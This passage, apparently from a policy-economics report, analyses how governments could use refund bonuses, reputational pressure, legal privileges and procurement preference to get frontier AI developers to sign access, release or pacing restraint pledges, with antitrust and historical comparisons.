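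The CHIPS Act also paid for some restraint. Companies that took its grants had to agree not to substantially expand their advanced chip production in China for ten years, and to repay the money if they did. TSMC and Samsung, which both have factories in China, accepted $6.6bn and about $4.7bn on those terms. So very large companies will accept limits for a few billion dollars, at least when the money also helps pay for factories they want. But in August 2025 the government converted Intel's unpaid grants into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. A developer aware of this would want a government's bonus held in escrow before it signed.

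### Paying for restraint

The US government has paid farmers to leave land unplanted since the 1930s. Under the current scheme, the Conservation Reserve Program, farmers offer land for 10 to 15 years and name the rent they would accept, up to a limit. The government then chooses the offers with the most environmental benefit for the money. In 2024 it was paying roughly $1.8bn a year for about 25 million acres. The bidding helps show what leaving land unplanted costs each farmer, but it works because the government can reject expensive offers, which a sponsor that needs all five developers cannot do.

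Restraint in one place can also cause expansion in another. *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program* (Wu, 2000) estimated that farmers in the central United States brought 20 acres of other land into cultivation for every 100 acres they retired. Roberts and Bucholtz (2005) replied that the correlation behind this estimate might be spurious. If the effect is real, it resembles the outsider's gain, because idle fields raise crop prices and make it more profitable to plough elsewhere.

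The best evidence that such payments work comes from forest conservation. Jayachandran and colleagues (2017), in *Cash for Carbon*, ran a randomised trial in 121 Ugandan villages. Landowners in about half of them could earn $28 a year for each hectare of forest they left standing. Over two years, tree cover fell by 4.2 per cent in those villages and by 9.1 per cent in the others. The landowners were poor and the sums mattered to them, so the trial is weak evidence about what would sway Google.

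Payments for restraint can also reward people for creating the problem. Under a United Nations carbon-trading scheme, refrigerant factories in China and India earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas they produced as waste. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories appear to have produced extra gas to destroy. A government that paid developers for each month of delay would encourage similar behaviour, since a firm could announce an ambitious schedule and then be paid for falling behind it. A refund bonus avoids this because it depends only on who has signed.

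In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil in the ground under part of the Yasuní national park, in the Amazon. Ecuador valued the oil at $7.2bn, and in return Correa asked the rest of the world to contribute half of that, $3.6bn, over 13 years. The United Nations Development Programme held the money in a trust fund, and larger donors received certificates that entitled them to a refund if Ecuador drilled.

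When Correa cancelled the plan in August 2013, the fund had received $13.3m, less than 0.4 per cent of the target. Donors had promised another $116m, much of it for related projects. Fundraising suffered because the appeal coincided with a financial crisis and Ecuador had recently defaulted on some of its debt. Correa also kept a backup plan to drill, which made his commitment look weak. Germany's development minister, Dirk Niebel, withdrew his support in 2010 because he objected to paying a country for not doing something and feared that others would ask for the same.

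Each government also had reason to let the others pay, because the climate would benefit equally whoever paid. The certificates protected donors from wasting their money but gave them no reason to go first. In Tabarrok's terms, Ecuador offered assurance without a bonus. Oil production began in 2016. In 2023 Ecuadorians voted by about 59 per cent to 41 to stop the drilling, without any payment from abroad.

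A group of governments asked to fill a $4.8bn bonus pool would face the same temptation to let others pay. Their task would be easier than Ecuador's in one respect, because they would get their money back if the pledge succeeded. One rich government would avoid the problem by funding the whole pool itself.

### Rivals who agree to slow down

A pledge can also fail because it is illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, courts can treat a slowdown as a bare agreement to limit output, which is illegal per se, whatever its justification. They can also treat it as part of a legitimate collaboration and apply the rule of reason, weighing its benefits to competition against the harm.

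Safety is a weaker defence against antitrust claims than it sounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerously cheap work. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision may prevent courts from weighing safety against competition at all. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and are lawful as part of a wider collaboration.

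The wording of a pledge therefore matters. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had limited their options by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures and let the delays follow. On that view, the access pledge is fairly safe because a firm can admit evaluators without coordinating its products with anyone. The release pledge is riskier because it affects when models reach customers, though each firm could still decide when to submit a model for testing. The pacing pledge would be the hardest to defend because it explicitly limits development.

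EU law is at least as strict. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a pacing pledge almost exactly. In 2021 the European Commission fined carmakers €875m for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. An agreement is exempt if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. On these grounds, the Commission in 1999 exempted an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. A pledge by all the leading US developers might not leave enough competition, although Chinese and European developers would still compete with them.

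No court appears to have ruled on a sponsor that pays rivals if their agreement fails. The nearest European case concerned Ireland's ten main beef processors, which planned in 2002 to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter. The firms that stayed in business would compensate those that left. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2008 that the plan's object was to restrict competition, even though a government task force had recommended reducing capacity. Selling no AI would not by itself protect a sponsor. In 2015 the same court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised cartel meetings for chemical makers without selling any chemicals.

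A refund bonus is meant to persuade rivals to agree, and under US law an agreement can be illegal even if nobody carries it out. A sponsor could reply that the bonus never pays for restraint, because it falls due only when the pledge has no effect, but that would not remove the legal risk. Lawyers' fees and investigations would therefore add to the signing cost. Damages, which US courts triple in such cases, belong mainly in the joint cost, because customers have little to sue over unless the pledge takes effect. If a firm saw a one-in-ten chance of paying $3bn, its joint cost would rise by $0.3bn. A firm that expected to gain only $0.2bn would then refuse any bonus.

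A government sponsor would not automatically make the pledge lawful. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that they were immune because federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. But in 1943 it upheld a California programme that limited raisin sales, because the state itself had imposed the limits.

An administration could also try to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 for a pacing pledge. The act allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. For a pacing pledge, the administration would have to argue that slower AI development served national defence.

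### Requests for an exemption in 2026

Developers sought protection from antitrust law in 2026 but don't appear to have received any by early December. In September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Within days, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few allied companies should not write the rules under the protection of a waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver.

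The Justice Department was more receptive. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said it was considering whether to update a 2014 statement that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered to meet any frontier developer but that none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance in Congress, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

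In December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies began consulting on a replacement in February 2026 and closed the consultation in May. The agencies were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

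Most of the experts the Chamber consulted in November opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. This would suit a refund bonus because the sponsor could submit the full contract before any developer signed. During the pandemic the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that guidance controls only the agencies' enforcement. Courts may find it persuasive, but customers can still sue.

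Customers have already sued AI companies over much less than a signed contract. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies largely formed an illegal agreement on 12 September, when the leaders of the other three firms publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, the Los Angeles Times reported. The complaint may well fail because approving of an idea is different from agreeing to carry it out, but a binding pledge with money attached would remove that defence. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

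### The White House accord and the talks with China

The Trump administration is unlikely to sponsor a pacing pledge. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

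That preference led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and give an independent board committee the power to require fixes. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding".

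All five developers eligible for the example pledges signed the accord without being paid, as did the chipmaker Nvidia. A government's power to bring companies together can replace a small bonus. But the accord is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and it does not address the pace of training. Of the example pledges, it most resembles the access pledge, though an auditor hired by a company is likely to have less independence and a narrower view than evaluators with employee-like access.

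The signatories met officials again on 3 December to set dates. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (Reuters) reports that the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will "aim" to meet by then too. Also on 3 December, the Justice Department issued a memo on how companies should use AI and comply with existing law. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo cites the accord on internal controls, which may give the voluntary terms some indirect force. The department also says in the memo that it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI.

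The administration has also been willing to talk to China. At a summit in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens to a nuclear hotline. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. China's statement called it an AI dialogue.

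Before Trump's November visit to Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and let each side warn the other of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* mentions no limit on the speed of development among these aims. Shared testing methods could still help the release pledge, because if Chinese developers had to pass similar tests, US firms would lose fewer customers to them while waiting, and the joint cost would fall.

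### Passing a law instead

A government that can afford the bonus can usually legislate instead. Doing so would save little money if a unanimous pledge would have succeeded, because the sponsor of a successful pledge pays almost nothing. The greater advantage of a law is that it binds firms that would lose from restraint, which no refund bonus can persuade to join. A law can also cover new entrants and punish cheating. It avoids most of the antitrust problem as well, because developers that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another.

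In the United States, an agency generally cannot promise money that Congress has not provided. Congress would have to vote for the bonus pool, and it could use the same bill to require the restraint. The argument that a bonus could take effect before Congress passed a law is therefore mostly wrong there.

A bonus pool might still get through the Senate as part of a budget bill, which the majority party can pass with 51 votes. Most other bills need 60 to overcome a filibuster. Senate rules exclude provisions from a budget bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. A limit on training would probably break this rule, but a bonus pool might not. In 2025, supporters of a ban on state AI laws rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money to get around the same rule. The Senate then removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1, so the procedure helps only if a majority wants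 the policy.

A better argument for the bonus is that a government can pay companies it cannot regulate. The United Kingdom has no power to limit training in Texas, but it could put $4.8bn in escrow for the five developers. It would probably hesitate, because it would bear the whole risk of failure while the rest of the world shared the benefit. The US government might also object to an ally paying US companies to slow down. The argument would matter more for a pledge that included foreign firms, since all five developers are American and one legislature could bind them all. But Chinese developers would be unlikely to sign without their government's approval, and if that government approved, it could order them to comply without a bonus.

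Legislation and a bonus can also work together. Suppose a unanimous pledge would cost a reluctant firm $5bn, signing would cost it another $0.5bn, and a stricter law would cost it $8bn. If the firm expects the law to follow whenever the pledge fails, it will prefer to sign. Even if it is unsure, it should sign as long as it puts the chance of the law at 69 per cent or more and the bonus exceeds its signing cost. A credible threat to legislate can therefore persuade the one holdout that would defeat an ordinary refund bonus. But companies must believe that the legislature will act, and by December neither Congress nor the administration had given them much reason to.

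Governments sometimes pass a law and also pay the companies it affects. Germany passed a law in 2020 to end coal power and promised the energy companies RWE and LEAG up to €4.35bn for closing their lignite plants early. Because EU rules restrict government aid to individual companies, the European Commission had to approve the payments, which took more than three years in RWE's case. An EU government that sponsored a refund bonus might face a similar review before it could make a firm offer.

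## Reputation in place of money

If a pledge fails and the sponsor publishes the list of signatures, customers, employees and officials can credit the firms that signed and blame those that didn't. The prospect of credit or blame gives developers a reason to sign and requires no bonus pool. Concern for their standing with the government probably helped persuade all five developers to join the White House accord, which paid them nothing.

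### Credit and blame in the inequality

Let E be the credit a signer earns if the pledge fails, and D the damage that blame does to a firm that refuses, both measured in dollars of profit. Under a unanimous pledge, credit replaces the refund bonus, F, because a signer earns it only if some other firm refuses. Blame lowers the payoff from refusing, which used to be zero, to −D. A firm should therefore sign when

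p(V − S) + (1 − p)E + D ≥ c,

where p is still the firm's estimate of the chance that the other four will sign.

The chance of failure, 1 − p, multiplies the credit but not the blame. A firm that refuses a unanimous pledge makes it fail, so it is certain to be on the list of holdouts. Blame can therefore bring in a firm that no refund bonus could. If the firm that would lose $5bn if the pledge took effect and would spend $0.5bn on signing is 99 per cent sure that the others will sign, it needs a refund bonus of $545bn, but $5.45bn of blame would be enough. Blame above $5.5bn would make signing its best choice whatever the others did.

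When four signatures out of five are enough, a firm should sign if

(1 − a)E + a(V − S) − c ≥ r(V + G) − D.

The uncertain firm needed a $45.5bn bonus, which it had a one-in-five chance of receiving. It would also sign to avoid blame equivalent to a $9.1bn loss, if people blamed it for staying out whether or not the pledge took effect. If they forgave it once the other four had reached the threshold, the blame would have to be equivalent to a $22.75bn loss.

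Blame also makes side deals more expensive. If the firm that refuses a unanimous pledge suffers blame worth $2bn, the others must compensate it for that too. This raises the bonus at which such deals become profitable from $2.5bn to $3bn.

E and D depend on how many firms sign. If four sign, the fifth takes all the blame. If only one signs, it stands out, and each of the four holdouts can excuse itself by pointing to the others. The economists Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, find a similar pattern in a model of good deeds. People act mainly to avoid stigma when most others are willing, and mainly to gain distinction when few are. Blame is therefore likely to be strongest when p is high, which is when a refund bonus is weakest. But if every firm expects the others to refuse, none has much blame to fear, and Tabarrok's self-fulfilling pessimism can return unless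 the credit for a lone signer covers the signing cost.

### Who has to be watching

For any of this to work, the sponsor has to publish the names of both signers and holdouts and set a firm deadline. Without a deadline, a reluctant developer can say indefinitely that it is studying the terms. Signatures can still be sealed, as long as the trustee announces all the names on the same day.

The audience must also be able to make a firm lose money. If Anthropic lost 1 per cent of its revenue for a year, and half of that would have been profit, it would be about $0.4bn worse off. That is several times the highest estimate of the cost of signing the access pledge. If 1 per cent of its 5,300 employees left and each cost $2m to replace, it would lose about $0.1bn.

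Employees may be the most attentive audience, since more than a thousand of them signed July's statement on pacing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when it affects recruitment or relations with regulators. But employees do not always prevail. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records dissent among Google DeepMind's staff over military contracts, yet the company dropped its earlier ban on military work and sought defence partnerships. A sponsor would need to know how many engineers a holdout would lose, and neither source gives a figure.

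Officials can penalize a company more heavily, though not always for the behavior a sponsor wants to discourage. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. An administration that dislikes talk of slowing down might reward a company for refusing a pacing pledge.

### Promises to governments

Two earlier sets of promises show how developers behave when only their reputation is at stake. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024 on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments. A company scored a point only if its own publications through the end of 2024 showed that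 it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 companies scoring zero. Some of them may have had good security that they didn't disclose, since the method counts undisclosed measures as failures. It also cannot separate what companies did because of the commitments from what they would have done anyway.

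Nobody had arranged to monitor these commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making such promises, companies publish a report on what they did about each one. A sponsor could easily write that requirement into a pledge.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more precise. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out what levels of risk would be intolerable and how it would respond. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those levels. Four more companies joined later.

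These commitments had a February 2025 deadline, so outsiders could tell who had missed it. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that month that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not done everything they had promised. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had no published framework that November. Meta and xAI had published theirs by the following summer.

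| Developer | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Seoul framework, summer 2026 | Safety Index grade, July 2026 (previous grade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60% | Published, mostly in force | C+ (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published, partly in force | C (C+) |
| Google | At least 60% | Published, partly in force | C (C) |
| Meta | At least 60% | Published, mostly in force | D+ (D) |
| xAI | Not a signatory | Published, partly in force | F (D) |

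A company can publish a framework without committing to much. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, so an outsider would struggle to prove that a company had broken a commitment.

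It is also hard to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standardised external audits exist. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) names only two companies that had committed to commission such reviews, Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42.

Developers kept the easier part of the Seoul promise better than the harder part. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, in some cases because of what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. An assurance contract would remove the excuse about competitors, but the prospect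 of embarrassment was not enough to preserve these pledges, even though they were public promises to governments.

### Safety ratings and the firms' response

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using a scale from F to A+. No company scored above C+. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause, which they said had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic still came first, with the same overall grade as before, so even close observers penalised it only slightly for abandoning an expensive promise.

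Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it published a fuller safety framework and carried out more evaluations. The Future of Life Institute notes that US and European compliance deadlines were approaching when developers updated their frameworks, so Meta's changes may not have been a response to its poor grade in the previous edition. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time, did not answer the institute's survey. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so not answering lowers a company's score, but this apparently did not deter xAI.

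Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta's place in the index rose anyway. A safety pledge might attract more attention than a European compliance document, but a sponsor should not assume that a list of signatories will hurt the one company missing from it.

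xAI's record suggests that it matters who is asking. The company ignored a nonprofit's survey but signed the Seoul commitments, part of the European code and the White House accord, all of which had governments behind them.

### The chemical industry's pledge

The best measurements of how well a pledge works without sanctions come from the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so even a careful company suffered for the mistakes of the rest.

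In 1989 the main US trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association did not require outside checks. When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

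"Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (King and Lenox, 2000) examines Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. It uses the US government's register of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. The study weights 246 chemicals by toxicity and compares each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. The firms that joined tended to be larger and better known than the others, but also to pollute more than similar firms. After joining, they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did.

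The difference in speed is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test depends on the relatively few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would make them look dirtier. But none of the tests showed that membership made firms improve faster.

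Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at roughly their old pace. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew attention to the non-members. If they are right, non-members responded more to blame than members did to credit.

Membership may also have been what the paper calls a "smoke screen", since good and bad companies looked alike once all of them had signed. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties and informed outsiders who can investigate each firm. They contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear industry's programme, which had fewer members and a regulator that could shut a plant down. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited this research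 with helping Responsible Care to improve, which suggests that public criticism can work when it is backed by measurements.

An AI pledge would have an advantage over Responsible Care because the audience could decide who deserves credit for signing by reading a list of names, whereas judging pollution took ten years of data. But compliance would be as hard to observe as it was in the chemical industry, and a firm that expects to cheat undetected will sign even if it gains very little credit. The access pledge partly solves this problem because the evaluators it admits are informed outsiders.

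### Signing for show

A developer can earn credit with little sacrifice by signing a pledge it expects to fail, just as it could collect a cash bonus that way. The Midas Project gave a similar warning after Seoul, when it urged governments to make sure companies did not profit from safety promises they failed to keep.

Several developers have already offered to slow or pause development, but these offers commit them to little. The Future of Life Institute objects that the offers would take effect only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. It adds that the offers don't specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

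A sponsor could replace vague conditions with a published contract that specifies a threshold, a deadline and a judge. A company that had called for joint restraint would then have to sign it or explain what was wrong with it. The company could still object that the contract left out China, but it would have to defend that objection for each pledge, and it is a weak objection to the access pledge.

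Observers can also withhold credit from a company they do not believe, whereas a sponsor has to pay a cash bonus to everyone who signed. If observers cut the credit to $0.5bn, no more than the company spent on signing, the company could at best break even, unless it also feared blame for refusing. Observers would have some evidence of its sincerity, such as whether it had lobbied against similar rules, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care program suggests they may not check.

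### When payment spoils the signal

Adding a cash bonus to reputation can also backfire, because a paid signature is weaker evidence of goodwill. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, what a person gets from a good deed is

satisfaction from the deed + value of the payment − cost + credit for seeming generous − discredit for seeming greedy.

Observers see the deed and the payment but have to infer the motive, and the last two terms depend on what they infer. These terms matter more when the deed is more visible. A payment makes the deed more attractive, but it also leads observers to suspect that the person did it for the money. If people lose more in reputation than they gain from the payment, fewer of them act. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which schoolchildren collecting for charity raised less when they were rewarded for their performance, although they also cite plenty of evidence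 that incentives work in other settings.

Suppose an AI developer expects a pledge to fail, and signing would cost it $0.5bn but earn it a reputational gain worth $0.6bn. It would sign without a bonus. Now suppose a sponsor offers $0.2bn to make sure, and observers conclude that the developer is signing for the money, which cuts the reputational gain to $0.2bn. The developer would then receive $0.4bn in total, less than the cost of signing, so it would refuse. A small bonus can therefore be worse than none. If a sponsor offers a bonus, it should cover the full cost of signing without relying on reputation.

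This problem is probably milder for a trillion-dollar company than for a volunteer. People already assume that companies want money, so there is less goodwill to doubt. A bonus that only covers legal fees and management time also looks more like reimbursement than profit. And people should blame a firm more for refusing to sign if it is offered payment, because it can no longer use the cost of signing as an excuse.

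Turning down the bonus may not protect a developer's credit for signing. Bénabou and Tirole show that when people differ in how much they care about their image, publicity reduces the credit for a good deed much as money does, because a conspicuous deed looks like a bid for praise. A company that announced it was refusing $0.6bn might invite that suspicion. It could instead direct the money to a charity named in the contract, with the same option open to every signer.

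### How much blame each pledge would need

If Anthropic saw no value in a pledge's success, it would be sure to sign only if the blame for refusing exceeded its joint cost and signing cost combined. The table gives that amount as a share of its $81bn annual revenue, again assuming that half of any lost revenue would have been profit.

| Pledge | Blame needed ($bn) | Revenue Anthropic would have to lose for a year |
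|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.01–0.3 | Less than 1% |
| Release | 0.7–5.5 | 2–14% |
| Pacing | 7.6–36 | 19–89% |

Reputation could be enough for the access pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI promised access without a bonus, so public pressure would mainly have to move Google, Meta and xAI. Even at the highest estimates, none of the three would need blame equivalent to more than a $0.5bn loss. xAI is the doubtful case because it is indifferent to ratings, and a request from the US government would probably move it more than a nonprofit's list. If xAI still refused, the sponsor could accept four signatures out of five, because a developer gains almost nothing by staying out.

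For the release pledge, reputation could plausibly cover the signing cost of at most $0.5bn if all five firms already expected to gain from success. It is unlikely to bring in a firm that expected to lose several billion dollars. Outside testing is easy for customers to understand, and a large business customer could refuse to buy untested models, which would hurt a holdout more than bad publicity would.

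The pacing pledge requires the kind of restraint that four of the five developers have already publicly backed away from. Anthropic grew quickly after it dropped its own promise. It might have grown faster if it had kept the promise, but nothing in its results suggests that customers or investors would take away a fifth of its revenue, roughly the smallest loss that would move a firm that saw no benefit in slowing down.

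## Procurement preference and legal privileges in place of money

A government can also reward signers by buying from them first or by making them harder to sue. Neither reward needs a bonus pool, but the effect depends on when signers receive it. A reward given when the pledge falls short of its threshold is a refund bonus in kind. A reward given when the pledge takes effect makes part of the gain excludable, because only signers receive that part.

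### Benefits that only signers receive

In Tabarrok's toll-bridge case, people who refuse to sign get nothing even if the contract succeeds, so signing is best for everyone at any threshold. An AI pledge cannot exclude outsiders as completely. A developer that stays out still benefits from a lower risk of disaster, and it may also take customers from the signers.

Let R be a benefit that only signers receive when the pledge takes effect. If enough other firms have signed already, one more firm gets V − S + R − c by joining and V + G by staying out. It should join only if

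R > S + c + G.

V drops out because the firm enjoys the added safety either way. In the earlier four-of-five example, with S = 10, c = 0.5 and G = 5, the reserved benefit must be worth more than $15.5bn to each signer. Together with a refund bonus of just over $0.5bn, that would make signing the best choice whatever the others did, as in Tabarrok's bridge example. If all five firms signed, the benefit would have to be worth more than $77.5bn in total.

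A firm that is unsure what the others will do, and that needed a $45.5bn refund bonus to sign, would sign for a reserved benefit of about $11.4bn because it has a four-in-five chance of receiving it. If exactly four firms signed, the government would provide $45.5bn of benefits, a third of the $136.5bn bonus pool. But it would provide them whenever the pledge succeeded, so its average cost would be $36.4bn, compared with $27.3bn for the refund bonus.

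If a firm would lose from a unanimous pledge, a sponsor would have to pay it cash when the pledge succeeds. A reserved benefit can also replace that cash. The firm in the earlier example could receive its $5.5bn as contracts or legal protection.

Legal protection is worth as much to a firm when five have it as when one does, but a government buys only a limited amount of AI, so a preference in contracts is worth less to each firm when more firms share it. If all five developers sign, none has an advantage over the other four, and they can gain only what suppliers outside the group lose. If one refuses, the others share its contracts. Suppose the holdout had sold the government $0.2bn of services a year and half of that was profit. It would lose $0.1bn in annual profit, but each of the four signers would gain only $0.025bn. A preference therefore works mainly as a penalty on the holdout, much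 like blame, and is a weak refund bonus when a pledge fails by one signature.

Rewarding signers after the agreement fails is also hard to justify, since none of them is under any restraint. A government could still require them to admit evaluators to keep the benefit, but the benefit would then have to make up for a burden their rivals don't bear.

### What government contracts are worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each award was capped at $200m, the figure that UA.News' *Anthropic asks US appeals court to reconsider case over Pentagon decision* also gives for Anthropic's contract. That sum is a little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and less than two days of OpenAI's.

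In May 2026, the Pentagon made a second round of agreements with eight companies that would supply AI for its classified networks. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) reports that the department did not disclose what it would pay and that some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts.

| Developer | Pentagon award of July 2025 | Classified-network agreement of May 2026 | Other large federal business |
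|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $200m | No | None of comparable size |
| OpenAI | Up to $200m | Yes, sum undisclosed | None of comparable size |
| Google | Up to $200m | Yes, sum undisclosed | Share of a Pentagon cloud contract with a $9bn ceiling |
| xAI | Up to $200m | Yes, through SpaceX, sum undisclosed | Its parent's rocket launches, including $5.9bn of military launches awarded in 2025 |
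| Meta | None | No | None of comparable size |

Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the federal government a year of their chatbots for $1, and Google and xAI soon went below that price. The companies presumably hoped for larger sales later or for goodwill, so current payments understate what they would give up to keep the government as a customer. But a government cannot offer much of a preference while it buys at these prices.

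Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports, citing the company's prospectus, that government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue. At the October run rate, 1 per cent would be $0.8bn a year. If half were profit, as the earlier estimates assume for lost revenue, all its government business would be worth at most $0.4bn a year to Anthropic.

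The next table shows the amount of government contracts needed to cover the cost of each pledge, at the same profit margin. The last row adds Anthropic's joint cost and signing cost to the outsider's gain. This total would make joining worthwhile even if the pledge could take effect without Anthropic.

| Extra government contracts needed ($bn) | Access pledge | Release pledge | Pacing pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
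| To replace each signer's refund bonus | 0.02–0.24 | 0.12–1.2 | 0.24–2.4 |
| To cover Anthropic's joint cost | 0–0.4 | 1.2–10 | 15–70 |
| To stop Anthropic from preferring to stay out | 0.02–0.6 | 3.3–23 | 27–108 |

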